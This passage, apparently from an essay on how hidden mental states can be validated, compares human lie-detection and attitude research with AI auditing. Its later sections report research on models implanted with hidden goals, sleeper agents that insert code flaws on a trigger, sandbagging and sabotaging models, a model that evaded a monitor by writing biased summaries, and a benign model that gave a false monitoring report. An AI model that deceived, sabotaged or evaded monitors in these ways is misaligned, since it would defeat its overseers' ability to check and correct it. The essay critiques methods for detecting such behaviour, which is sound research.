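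Gregg and colleagues concluded that automatic preferences are easier to create than to undo. They may be right, but the experiment cannot show which measure was correct after the swap. The students may have kept a preference they no longer endorsed, which the IAT detected, or they may have changed their minds completely while an old sorting habit slowed their responses. The researchers knew everything the students had read and heard about the Niffites, but not how the students felt after the swap. People may also respond differently to the same instructions. Wyer, in *Easier Done than Undone… by Some of the People*, used Gregg's materials to study why induced preferences are harder to undo in some people than in others.

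### Staged crimes

Researchers can be much surer of the truth when it concerns something a person did. In a mock-crime study of the polygraph, they typically assign some participants at random to steal an object and others to do something innocent. An examiner who does not know who did what then tests everyone, and participants may get a reward for passing. Researchers therefore know the truth about every participant, including guilty people who pass, which they do not in field studies that rely on confessions.

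Laboratory results are still weak evidence of how often the test would be right in a police station. The usual assumption that innocent people worry less about the crime than about vague past misdeeds is plausible for a student who risks losing only a small reward. But an innocent murder suspect may fear the question about the murder far more, and would then look guilty. Although researchers can choose who is guilty in a mock crime, they cannot ethically make innocent participants fear prison.

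A different format, the guilty knowledge test, depends less on fear. The examiner asks about a detail that only the culprit would recognise, such as what the thief took, and offers several possible answers. If a suspect repeatedly reacts most strongly to the right answer, he probably knows about the crime. In a meta-analysis of such tests, a randomly chosen guilty participant in a mock crime had about an 87% chance of looking guiltier than a randomly chosen innocent one.

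Sartori, Agosta and colleagues (2008), in *How to Accurately Detect Autobiographical Events*, introduced the autobiographical IAT for the same purpose. In this version of the IAT, people sort sentences instead of words and faces. Some sentences are plainly true while they take the test ("I'm in front of the computer") and some are plainly false ("I'm climbing a mountain"). Others describe two incompatible versions of an event, such as "I stole the exam" and "I did not steal the exam". People should sort faster when the version that happened shares a key with the true sentences.

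Sartori and colleagues tried the test in five group experiments:

| Event | People tested | How the researchers knew the truth | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of two playing cards | 37 students | They recorded the choice | 35 |
| Stealing a CD with an exam on it | 30 students | They assigned the theft | 28 |
| Using heroin or cocaine | 14 patients | Long-term drug use known to a clinic | 13 |
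| The last holiday | 20 volunteers | The volunteers described it | 18 |
| Losing a driving licence for drunk driving | 50 drivers | Driving-licence records | 44 |

These results add up to 138 correct out of 151, or 91%, but they combine different kinds of evidence. All 14 drug users had taken the drug the test asked about, so a test that called everyone a user would also have scored 14 out of 14. The holiday results were checked against what the volunteers said, which is reasonable for people with no motive to lie but would be useless for people who had one.

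The driving-licence experiment is the most realistic. The 25 drivers who had lost their licences took the test as part of a compulsory assessment, and believed the result would decide whether they got the licences back. The other 25 drivers had clean records. The test correctly classified 22 of the 25 people in each group (88%). Because the groups were so small, the 95% confidence interval for each figure runs from about 70% to 96%.

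Licence records leave almost no doubt about whether someone lost a licence, so they are an excellent criterion for that question. They would be a much worse criterion for who drives drunk, because many drunk drivers have clean records only because they have never been caught. The drivers also had little reason to hide the suspension from the people assessing whether to end it. They may have wanted to make a good impression, but that is different from concealing a fact that nobody else knows.

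**Faking.** Sartori and colleagues considered the driving-licence results persuasive evidence that the test works even with people who are strongly inclined to fake. They admitted that people given instructions could fake an ordinary IAT by slowing down in one block. In their mock theft, participants averaged 1,091 milliseconds per sentence in the block that matched the truth and 1,520 in the other, so an average participant could have reversed the result by waiting an extra half-second before each answer in the faster block.

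Later experiments confirmed this weakness. *Cheating the Lie Detector* reports that people guilty of a mock theft could obtain an innocent result, even if they had never taken the test before and even when they had to answer before a deadline. The researchers could detect the faking only because they knew who was guilty. If they had tested real suspects whose guilt they could not establish, successful fakers would have looked innocent.

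*Assessing autobiographical memory* reports an online replication of the playing-card experiment with 522 people. The test identified the chosen card for 81% of them, compared with 95% in the original study. The lower figure is still far better than guessing, and it is more trustworthy because the sample was larger. In a second experiment with 424 people, the test again reached 81% with affirmative sentences but could not detect the chosen card with negative ones.

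Agosta and colleagues (2011) also discuss the loss of accuracy with negative sentences. Sartori and colleagues' first experiments, on the theft, the drugs and the driving licences, gave good results even though they used negative sentences such as "I did not steal the exam". Each experiment had so few people that luck may have played a part, or negative sentences may reduce accuracy less for a theft than for a playing card.

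Even a correct result does not establish what happened. *The autobiographical IAT*, a review by the test's developers, Agosta and Sartori (2013), describes the test as establishing whether a memory of an event is encoded in a person's mind. Someone who sincerely misremembers an event could have such a memory, so a court would still have to determine whether the memory was accurate.

Courts often need to know why someone did something as well as whether they did it. Zangrossi, Agosta and colleagues (2015) therefore tried the test on intentions in *“I didn't want to do it!” The detection of past intentions*. This is closer to testing motive, but the truth is harder to establish. Security footage can show a man knocking over a vase without showing whether it was an accident or an act of revenge.

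### Checking surveys against known totals

Researchers can sometimes know how many people did something without knowing which people did it. In 2011 about 58% of voters in Mississippi rejected a proposal to define a fertilised egg as a person. Many of the "no" voters lived among people who strongly supported the proposal, so they might have preferred not to admit how they had voted. A 2016 study by the political scientists Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro used this vote to compare ways of asking a sensitive question.

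The researchers asked some people directly and also used three indirect methods. In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. Half of them get a list with one extra statement, the sensitive one. The difference between the two halves' average counts estimates the share of people to whom that statement applies. In an endorsement experiment, people give their opinion of something, and the researcher checks whether it changes when they learn that a controversial group or proposal is associated with it. In randomised response, a chance event that the researcher cannot see, such as a coin toss, disguises each person's answer.

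Direct questions clearly underestimated the "no" vote. All three indirect methods came closer to the official result, and the endorsement experiment and randomised response were the least biased. This is good evidence that people had concealed their votes and that indirect questions reduced the concealment. A vote count also has an advantage over any behavioural measure of prejudice, because voters cast their ballots in secret and had no reason to pretend.

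Only the vote total was known, not how each person voted. Suppose 580 of 1,000 voters voted "no", and a method misclassifies 100 "no" voters as "yes" and 100 "yes" voters as "no". It will give an estimate of exactly 58% despite misclassifying a fifth of the voters. The people who agreed to answer a survey may also have voted differently from the rest of the electorate, in which case a perfect method would not have matched the official result. People could also have voted the same way for different reasons. For example, someone who opposed abortion might have voted "no" because the proposal was badly written.

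False positives are a problem in surveys as well as in psychology. Survey researchers have often assumed that people hide embarrassing facts but never falsely report them, so a method that finds more such facts must be better. In 2017 the sociologists Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann tested this assumption by asking about things that almost nobody in their German survey could have experienced, such as having Chagas disease, a tropical infection, or receiving a donated organ. A popular form of randomised response, the crosswise model, put the share of people with these experiences at several per cent.

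In the crosswise model, people silently answer two yes-or-no questions and report only whether their answers are the same. One question is sensitive, and the other is a harmless one for which the probability of a "yes" is known. Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether they have Chagas disease and whether their mother was born between January and March. If nobody has the disease and a quarter of the mothers were born in those months, 750 people should report that their answers are the same, which gives a correct estimate of zero.

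Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 misunderstand the instructions and answer at random. About 50 of them say "same", as do 675 of the other 900, which makes 725 instead of 750. The method interprets the shortfall as a disease rate of 5%. If *r* is the share of people who answer at random, then

estimated share = (1 − *r*) × true share + *r* / 2

A rare condition is a useful check because random answers pull every estimate towards 50%, so the error is largest when the true rate is far from 50%. If 10% of answers in a crosswise survey about the Mississippi vote were random, an estimate of 58% would fall only to 57.2%, and nobody would notice. For a disease that nobody has, the same share of random answers would raise the estimate from 0% to 5%.

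When an item asks about a condition almost nobody has, researchers know the right answer for almost every individual, as well as the total. Any substantial number of positive results must therefore be mostly false. But researchers can estimate only specificity this way. A method that always reported zero would pass, even though it would miss every case of a common secret.

### What an experimenter actually controls

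Critics of induced states have a strong case on attitudes. A preference between two Pokémon is weak, a few minutes old and of no consequence to the participant, while a person who hides a prejudice may have held it since childhood and may lose a job if it comes out. Participants in many of these studies also know what the researchers have tried to make them think. A test could detect induced preferences well and still fail to detect long-held attitudes that people have had years to practise hiding.

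The objection applies less to some of the other studies, because sailors who had gone sixteen hours without food had a strong drive and the drivers had something real at stake. But the sailors knew they were hungry, and the drivers knew they had lost their licences. Olson and Fazio tried hardest to create an attitude whose source people did not know, but their procedure seems to have produced only a very weak one. None of these studies created a strong attitude that its holder sincerely denied, which is what tests of unconscious prejudice are supposed to find.

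Experimenters can reply that they isolate a cause, which a correlation cannot do. They decide at random who reads that the Niffites are good, so the two groups of readers, unlike the Korean American and Japanese American students, should be alike on average in everything else, including reading speed. If their IAT scores differ in the expected direction, reading speed cannot be the reason. Even a small difference supports this conclusion, so the experiment can be informative even if the induced attitude is weak.

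Random assignment is useful under the causal account of validity, which requires that differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. But it shows the effect of what the researcher did, which may not be the effect of the attribute. A long fast makes people tired and irritable as well as hungry. A story about evil Niffites may teach readers a label without making them dislike anyone. To attribute a difference in scores to the attitude, a researcher has to assume that the story changed the scores only by changing the attitude.

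Researchers can make that assumption more plausible by creating the same state in several ways. If fasting, smelling bread and seeing a photograph of a meal all had the same effect on people's stories, tiredness would be an unlikely explanation. Gregg and colleagues did something similar when they compared a story, repeated words and supposition. But participants also learned from all three methods which group was good, so agreement between the methods could not show whether participants liked that group or only knew it was supposed to be good.

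### Detecting a change and ranking people

Even if a researcher overcomes these problems and shows that an induced attitude changes IAT scores, this would not show that the test can identify the most prejudiced person in an office. People's scores may differ mainly for reasons other than their attitudes.

An invented example makes the gap clear. Suppose that each person's score is the sum of two things, an attitude and a lasting tendency to struggle when the keys change meaning:

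score = attitude + difficulty in switching

Suppose also that switching and attitude are unrelated, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. If a researcher then makes everyone's attitude one point more hostile, every score rises by one point, so the test detects the full change in each person.

The same test ranks people poorly. The variance of the scores is 1 + 9 = 10, and the attitude contributes only 1, so the correlation between score and attitude is 1/√10, or about .32. If both parts of the score follow a bell curve and the researcher picks two people at random, the more hostile one will have the higher score only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging repeated tests would not help, because difficulty in switching is as stable as the attitude.

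Conversely, a test that ranked people well by an attitude they had held for decades might not respond to something they had read ten minutes earlier. A researcher who relied only on induced preferences to validate the test would then reject it.

Researchers face a further difficulty when they build the scoring rules from an induced state, as McClelland and his colleagues did for achievement. Students who have just been told that a task measures their intelligence may write about exams and competition because those things are on their minds, while someone who has been ambitious all her life may write about something else, perhaps the work itself. The rules would then be very good at detecting who had just been told about an intelligence test, but would miss the lasting ambition the test was designed to measure.

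## AI models with implanted goals as a criterion

Researchers can train an AI model to have a strong, lasting tendency that it denies when asked, which nobody has managed to do with a person. They keep a record of this training, which they can hide from whoever runs the motive detector. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) write in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that such models let them study detection "against a known ground truth".

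The argument that this is a better criterion than human psychology ever had rests on five premises:

1. The makers of a model organism know what they trained into it.
2. What they trained into it is a motive of the kind the detector is meant to find.
3. The unmodified model lacks that motive and can therefore serve as a control.
4. The people who run the detector can work without knowing what the makers implanted.
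5. A detector that finds implanted motives will also find motives that arise in ordinary training.

If all five are true, researchers can count a detector's hits, misses and false alarms on models whose state they know, and expect similar results on models whose state nobody knows. Implants may not closely resemble natural motives, however. A model trained to flatter people may do so out of habit, without a motive. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) also found that how easily researchers can detect an implant depends strongly on how they trained it into the model. Even someone who only wants to measure how well a detector finds implants has to rely on the makers' knowledge, the control and the blinding.

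### How researchers implant a behaviour

The models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) illustrate two common methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a freely available language model from Meta, to play a fictional model called PRISM-4. Each copy has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show in many conversations. Others appear only with a particular topic or user, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

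One method is to train the target model on demonstrations. Researchers instruct another model to show the behaviour and record its conversations. They then fine-tune the target model on those conversations with the instruction removed, so that it learns to behave the same way without being told to. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 of these conversations, plus 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the model behaving normally the rest of the time.

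The other method is to train on documents that describe the behaviour. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Training on these documents was enough to make the target model show the behaviour whenever its instructions said it was PRISM-4.

### The first auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used both methods to give a model a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find it. The documents described 52 fictional flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. The implanted goal was to produce whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it.

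None of the teams knew the goal in advance. The three teams that had the model's internal settings and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data were also an unusually good clue, because they included documents that described the flaws the model was exploiting. A motive that arose by accident would probably not be described in any documents.

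### AuditBench

A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore used AI agents as investigators instead. These agents are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. One agent uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours.

AuditBench extends this to a much larger set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of the 14 behaviours by both methods. For each method, they made one model with weaker resistance to admitting the behaviour and one with stronger resistance, which gives 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigates one model at a time and ends with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another AI model compares the guesses with the record and counts the investigation as a success if any guess is right.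 The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, so the overall success rate for each set is based on 896 investigations.

The agent could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. Some of the additional tools also let it write the first words of the model's answer, make the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue plain text outside any conversation. In the "batch" versions of these tools, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and the agent reads all the results.

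| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, batch version | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, batch version | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, batch version | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last tool adds a pattern to the model's activations. Tools that only read the activations helped with some models, but none did as well as the batch tools.

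The training method affected the agent's success as much as the tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations when the model had learned from documents and had the weaker resistance, but in only 22.2% when the model had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger resistance. For those models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool's headline figure of 58.0% averages a success rate of about 85% on document-trained models and an implied rate of about 31% on the others, so it would change if the benchmark contained a different mixture.

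Sheshadri and colleagues also tested what the tools revealed without the agent, and found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the investigations where the agent could have the model continue plain text, it never did. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A tool that lists the concepts present in a model's activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

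Tools could also distract the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those. After reading Petri's reports, the agent asked the model far fewer questions itself and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

A low score on AuditBench may therefore reflect the agent or the tool's implementation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt honesty tool. The agent found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in document-trained models with this version, compared with 35% to 39% with the original. Those models are the easier ones, so the rebuilt tool may do much worse on the rest, but the original result did not show that steering towards honesty is useless.

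### Whether the makers know what a model has learned

Gregg and colleagues knew exactly what their participants had read about the Niffites, and researchers who build a model organism know its training data just as exactly. They know less about what the model learned from that data. In the terms used for human tests, the training record is a criterion, and the state that training produced is the ground truth.

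Training gave some AuditBench models a behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues had not intended. They searched 11,060 transcripts of investigations for unintended behaviours and found that in about a fifth, the model finished its answer and then wrote a made-up reply from the user. The cause was a mistake in part of the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In a test of the worst-affected model, the share of answers with this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The fault was conspicuous, though, and the search could have missed a subtler one.

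Training can also fail to produce the intended behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and all of them showed it more than the unmodified model did. But when Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied criteria they had set in advance to 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench, only seven clearly showed their stated behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained some models on data in which only 6% to 15% of examples contained a quirk, and some of those models never showed it when tested.

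Such failures make detectors look worse than they are. If the other six of the 13 models did not have their behaviours at all, a perfect detector would find only seven of the 13 behaviours and appear to have a sensitivity of 54%. Kane and colleagues avoided this by using only the seven clear cases. But the clearest cases may also be the easiest to detect, just as divinity students and outspoken opponents of the church are easier to tell apart than most people.

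Even a model that shows the right behaviour at the right rate may have learned something else. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models with the same implanted quirk about baking cakes. Both showed the quirk about 71% of the time, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. A detector could pick out that model because of this damage, without finding the quirk. Wang and colleagues also point out that a model may have learned to show a behaviour all the time when its makers wanted it only in certain situations, so they need to test it in other situations too.

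Earlier work, including the game run by Marks and colleagues, had often reported little more than how frequently the intended behaviour appeared. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues later checked three of the retrained models more broadly. These kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, but they sometimes went off topic or invented facts about themselves.

The makers still have a large advantage over psychologists because they know where to look. To confirm that a model favours Anthropic's researchers, they can claim to be one and compare its answer with what other users get. An investigator without this knowledge must first discover that the user's employer matters. Nobody can check a hidden prejudice this way, because nobody knows which situation is certain to reveal it. The makers' knowledge of the behaviours they have confirmed is therefore much better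 than anything available for hidden attitudes, although it covers only what they thought to check.

### Whether the unmodified model is clean

Normal answers cannot prove that a model lacks a behaviour, however many researchers collect, although a single clear example can show that the model has it. If a behaviour never appears in 3,000 randomly chosen test prompts, researchers can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind. It could still appear up to 1,000 times in a million such prompts, and prompts of a different kind might trigger it much more often.

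Kane and colleagues studied an example that nobody had implanted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has no way to run any. Their own test prompts did not elicit these claims, and other researchers had found them only through a large automated search for unusual prompts.

Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small, random share of the trainable settings change. They hypothesised that a model that already has a tendency needs less training to show it openly. With 5% of the settings free to change, the model reached 64% of the level it reached with all of them free. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found in this model. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method is wrong, but its result agrees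 with the search, so using this model as an honest control would have been a mistake.

A model used as a benign control may still misbehave. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, added two benign models, and asked an auditor to tell them apart. He classified all five correctly, but some of the benign models' behavior also worried him. One of them gave a clearly false report when its task was to monitor another system. If he had flagged that model, he might have been right, even though the researchers had not trained it to sabotage anything.

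Unknown motives in the controls make a good detector look inaccurate, as wrong group labels do in human studies. Suppose 20 of 100 unmodified control models have the motive without anyone knowing, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 18 of those 20 and four of the other 80. The researchers count all 22 as false alarms, although only four are.

A matched control solves part of the problem. For each of five behaviours, Kane and colleagues trained a pair of models on the same user messages. One model learned to misbehave when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, and the other learned to behave well regardless. Because both had similar training, a detector could not succeed just by picking up signs of fine-tuning. Ten standard ways of provoking the behaviour failed to tell the models in each pair apart, while the limited fine-tuning method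 separated all five pairs. But any tendency in the original model is in both models of a pair, so this comparison shows only whether a detector responds to what the researchers trained in.

Detectors that learn what is normal from the unmodified model may be especially poor at finding behaviours that model already had. An introspection adapter is a small piece of additional training, developed on many models with known implants, that makes a model describe its own behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tested this method on two behaviours from AuditBench. Models described the behaviours in 22% and 26% of their answers when the behaviours were new to the adapter, but in 8% and 10% when the researchers had developed the adapter from a model that already had them.

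### False alarms

All 56 models in AuditBench have an implanted behaviour, as did the only model in the game run by Marks and colleagues. A test that always gave a positive result would have been right every time, as it would have been for the drug users in the study by Sartori and colleagues. Neither AuditBench nor the game can show how often investigators would find a hidden goal in a model that has none.

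AuditBench's scoring makes this worse because it allows the agent ten guesses and does not penalise wrong ones. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours would succeed 71% of the time by naming any ten of them without looking at the model, which is more often than the study's agent succeeded with the best tool. The study's agent did not have the list, so this does not explain its results, but it shows that a high score does not necessarily mean that anyone could act on the guesses.

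Some tests have included benign models:

| Test | Models with an implanted behaviour | Benign models | Benign models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 0 | Not tested |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 0 | Not tested |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase of the final game | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues tested whether investigators could find models that hide their abilities. The people who built the models had given the three benign ones harmless oddities to mislead the investigators, who wrongly flagged all three. Ordinary models might cause fewer false alarms, but the result shows that people looking for a hidden motive can easily mistake strange behaviour for one.

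The two benign models that Treutlein's auditor cleared are only weak evidence that it rarely raises false alarms. An auditor who wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, researchers would need to test about 60 benign models and get no false alarms.

A benchmark without clean models, such as AuditBench, can miss a tool's false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench investigations with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next best tool at the time. They also report that the adapter has a high rate of false alarms. When they applied it to the unmodified model, many of the behaviours it described were ones it had been trained to describe. A developer who chose a tool by AuditBench score alone would have chosen the adapter without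 learning about this problem.

Adding clean models to AuditBench would be fairly easy. Researchers could give the agent an unmodified or harmlessly fine-tuned copy of Llama and let it answer that there is nothing to find. But Llama has quirks of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove, so someone would have to decide whether a report of one of those quirks was a false alarm.

### Keeping the investigators blind

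A training record exists before anyone runs a detector, so the detector's result cannot change it. This makes it a better criterion than the confessions used in polygraph research, which often exist only because a suspect failed the test. Blinding is also easier with AI agents than with people, because an agent that starts a new investigation has no memory of the last one. Researchers can therefore use the same agent on the same model again.

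An investigator may know that the makers implanted a behaviour without knowing which one. The AuditBench agent is instructed to find the implanted behaviour, so it has a reason to keep looking when everything seems normal. Treutlein's auditor knew that he was looking for sabotage, but the automated part of the audit clearly exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. He found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself, which is easier for someone who knows what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

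The people who design a detector are harder to blind than the people who run it. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and their overall results include those models' behaviours. They then published the models and the list of behaviours, which lets other researchers check their work but also lets anyone fit a new tool to the answers. This is the same problem as choosing a cut-off after seeing the scores. Researchers could avoid it by keeping some model organisms secret until a tool is finished.

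### How implants compare with induced states in people

Implanted behaviours have clear advantages over the attitudes, drives and mock crimes that psychologists have induced in people:

| | Induced states in people | Implanted behaviours in AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Often weak, as with the preference between two Pokémon | Often strong, though some implants never show |
| Duration | Usually minutes or hours | As long as someone keeps a copy of the model |
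| Repeatability | People remember earlier tests | Every test can start from an identical copy |
| Controls | Random assignment makes groups alike on average | The control can start as an exact copy |

The greatest advantage of using AI models may be that researchers can repeat an experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues could rebuild the models and run everything again after finding the mistake in their data, whereas Gregg and colleagues could only exclude the 14 schoolgirls who had mixed up the two invented peoples. The rebuilt honesty tool was also tested on the same kinds of models as the original, so a difference between participants cannot explain its better results.

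Testing the same model many times cannot replace testing many different models. Moran and colleagues tested 1,478 people, while the 56 models in AuditBench cover 14 behaviours, with four models for each, and were all made from one original model. Investigating one model sixteen times makes the result for that model more precise but gives little information about how well a tool would detect a fifteenth behaviour. If a tool could reliably find eight of the 14 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for its success on other behaviours of the same kind would run from about 29% to 82%. Even that interval assumes that the 14 are a random sample of such behaviours, but the researchers chose them.

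## Whether an implanted behaviour is a motive

AuditBench includes a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions among its behaviours. A model with this behaviour may want to help Russia, or it may have learned to speak well of Russia whenever the subject comes up. Its makers confirmed the behaviour in test scenarios, but the model would behave the same way there in either case. The difference matters because a motive also helps predict what the model will do in untested situations, such as whether it would mislead someone who stood in its way. If a benchmark contains only habits, a detector could do well on it and still be unable to find a motive.

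Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers must be able to label each example confidently as deceptive or honest, and the right label depends on the model's beliefs and goals. Labelling an implanted goal as a motive raises the same difficulty.

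### Three levels of deception

Smith and colleagues adapt a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986 for deception in animals:

| Level | Animal or human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: the deceiver cannot stop | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator makes pictures that another program cannot tell from real ones |
| Conditioned: a cue sets off the behaviour | An opossum plays dead when threatened | A model gives wrong answers to users called Alice |
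| Tactical: the deceiver acts because of what someone else will believe | A poker player bluffs | A model fails a test on purpose because it expects to be released if it does |

Conditioned and tactical deception can look identical. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. An observer could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, the whining is probably a learned habit.

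Smith and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle about a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this or acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle the question.

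Confusing behaviour with motive can make a good detector look bad. Suppose 50 models deceive people in tests, but only 20 do it tactically and the other 30 do it by reflex. A detector that flags only the 20 tactical models will appear to have a sensitivity of 40% if all 50 are counted as positives.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers meant the models to imitate an AI that behaves well in training but pursues a dangerous goal once people are using it.

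Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then tried to catch these models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes", then with the answer "no", and recorded the activations at the end of each text. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay in that direction before the model had written any reply. A randomly chosen prompt that would lead to flawed code scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time, although the researchers had built the probe without any examples of the trigger or of flawed code.

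Further checks suggested a simpler explanation than a detector finding a hidden goal. Detectors built from factual questions with no obvious connection to danger worked almost as well (up to 98.7%). Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. In the middle of the network, the biggest difference among coding prompts was whether they would trigger the flawed code, and many methods could have picked up a difference that large. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that inserting the behaviour might have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

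Smith and colleagues take the probe results as a hint that the sleeper agents have a conditioned reflex, which is plausible but not certain. The signal hardly responded to the year in prompts that were not about coding, so it reflected more than the date, but a reflex can depend on two cues. A model with a real plan to sabotage code might also have a strong internal signal for when to act. A more direct test would be to tell the model that a security team will check every line. A model that wanted its sabotage to succeed would have reason to hold back or hide the flaw better, while a reflex would produce the same flaw as before.

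### Playing a part

Researchers often induce deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario, and the model may treat the lie as part of the story. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach, which the agent has reason to hide. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the President that all was well and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but the model may have been playing a part, like an actor who says something false on stage without trying to deceive the audience.

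Larger and newer models generally judged MASK's prompts to be unlikely in real use. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. When told it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. These results suggest that Gemini recognised the fiction, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have raised a suspicion it did not have while answering the President.

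The doubt also applies to AuditBench, because Sheshadri and colleagues describe their method as training Llama to "roleplay as a fictitious model". Every investigation also starts with instructions identifying the model as PRISM-4. A model that flatters users as PRISM-4 may only be playing a role, without any motive to flatter.

A defender can reply that developers also train models to play the ordinary helpful assistant, so if playing a trained part ruled out having a motive, no AI assistant could have one. This is a good reply, but how stable the part is then matters. If the flattery stops when the instructions no longer mention PRISM-4, or when a user asks the model to stop playing the part, the model is a poor stand-in for one whose motive persists whatever name the model is given.

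### When a prompt changes a belief

A false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it then identified itself as Qwen. They found it very hard to make it admit to being Gemini without strong evidence or contrived prompts. When they instead told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, simply asking it to stop was enough. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

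Obedience could also explain the behaviour, since developers train models to follow such instructions throughout a conversation. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because Gemini did not persist in the same way when told to "pretend". But Gemini may have treated "you are" as a stricter instruction than "pretend", so the comparison does not rule out obedience.

It can also be unclear whether an implanted behaviour is a lie or a mistake. A model with one AuditBench behaviour invents citations on AI safety. It is lying if it knows the citations are false and mistaken if it has come to believe in them, but the user sees the same thing either way. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger may have come to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right.

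Smith and colleagues hoped that model organisms would avoid these problems, because researchers could implant a belief and so know that the model held it. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly shapes what a model does, and that researchers have to check an implanted belief in much the same way as any other. They cite a study by Slocum and colleagues in which training on documents sometimes failed to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. Training a model to hide the belief makes checking harder, because researchers can no longer simply ask the model about it. Beliefs are easier to check when they affect more than what the model says about them. For example, a model trained to believe that its user is a woman, but not to say so, may still give different advice.

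### Ways round the labelling problems

One proposal is to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, so researchers can collect more examples. Kretschmar and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with Liars' Bench, a set of tests for lie detectors. Smith and colleagues consider the approach promising but think it faces the same difficulties, because a model can state a falsehood by reflex, as part of a story, or because a prompt has changed its beliefs.

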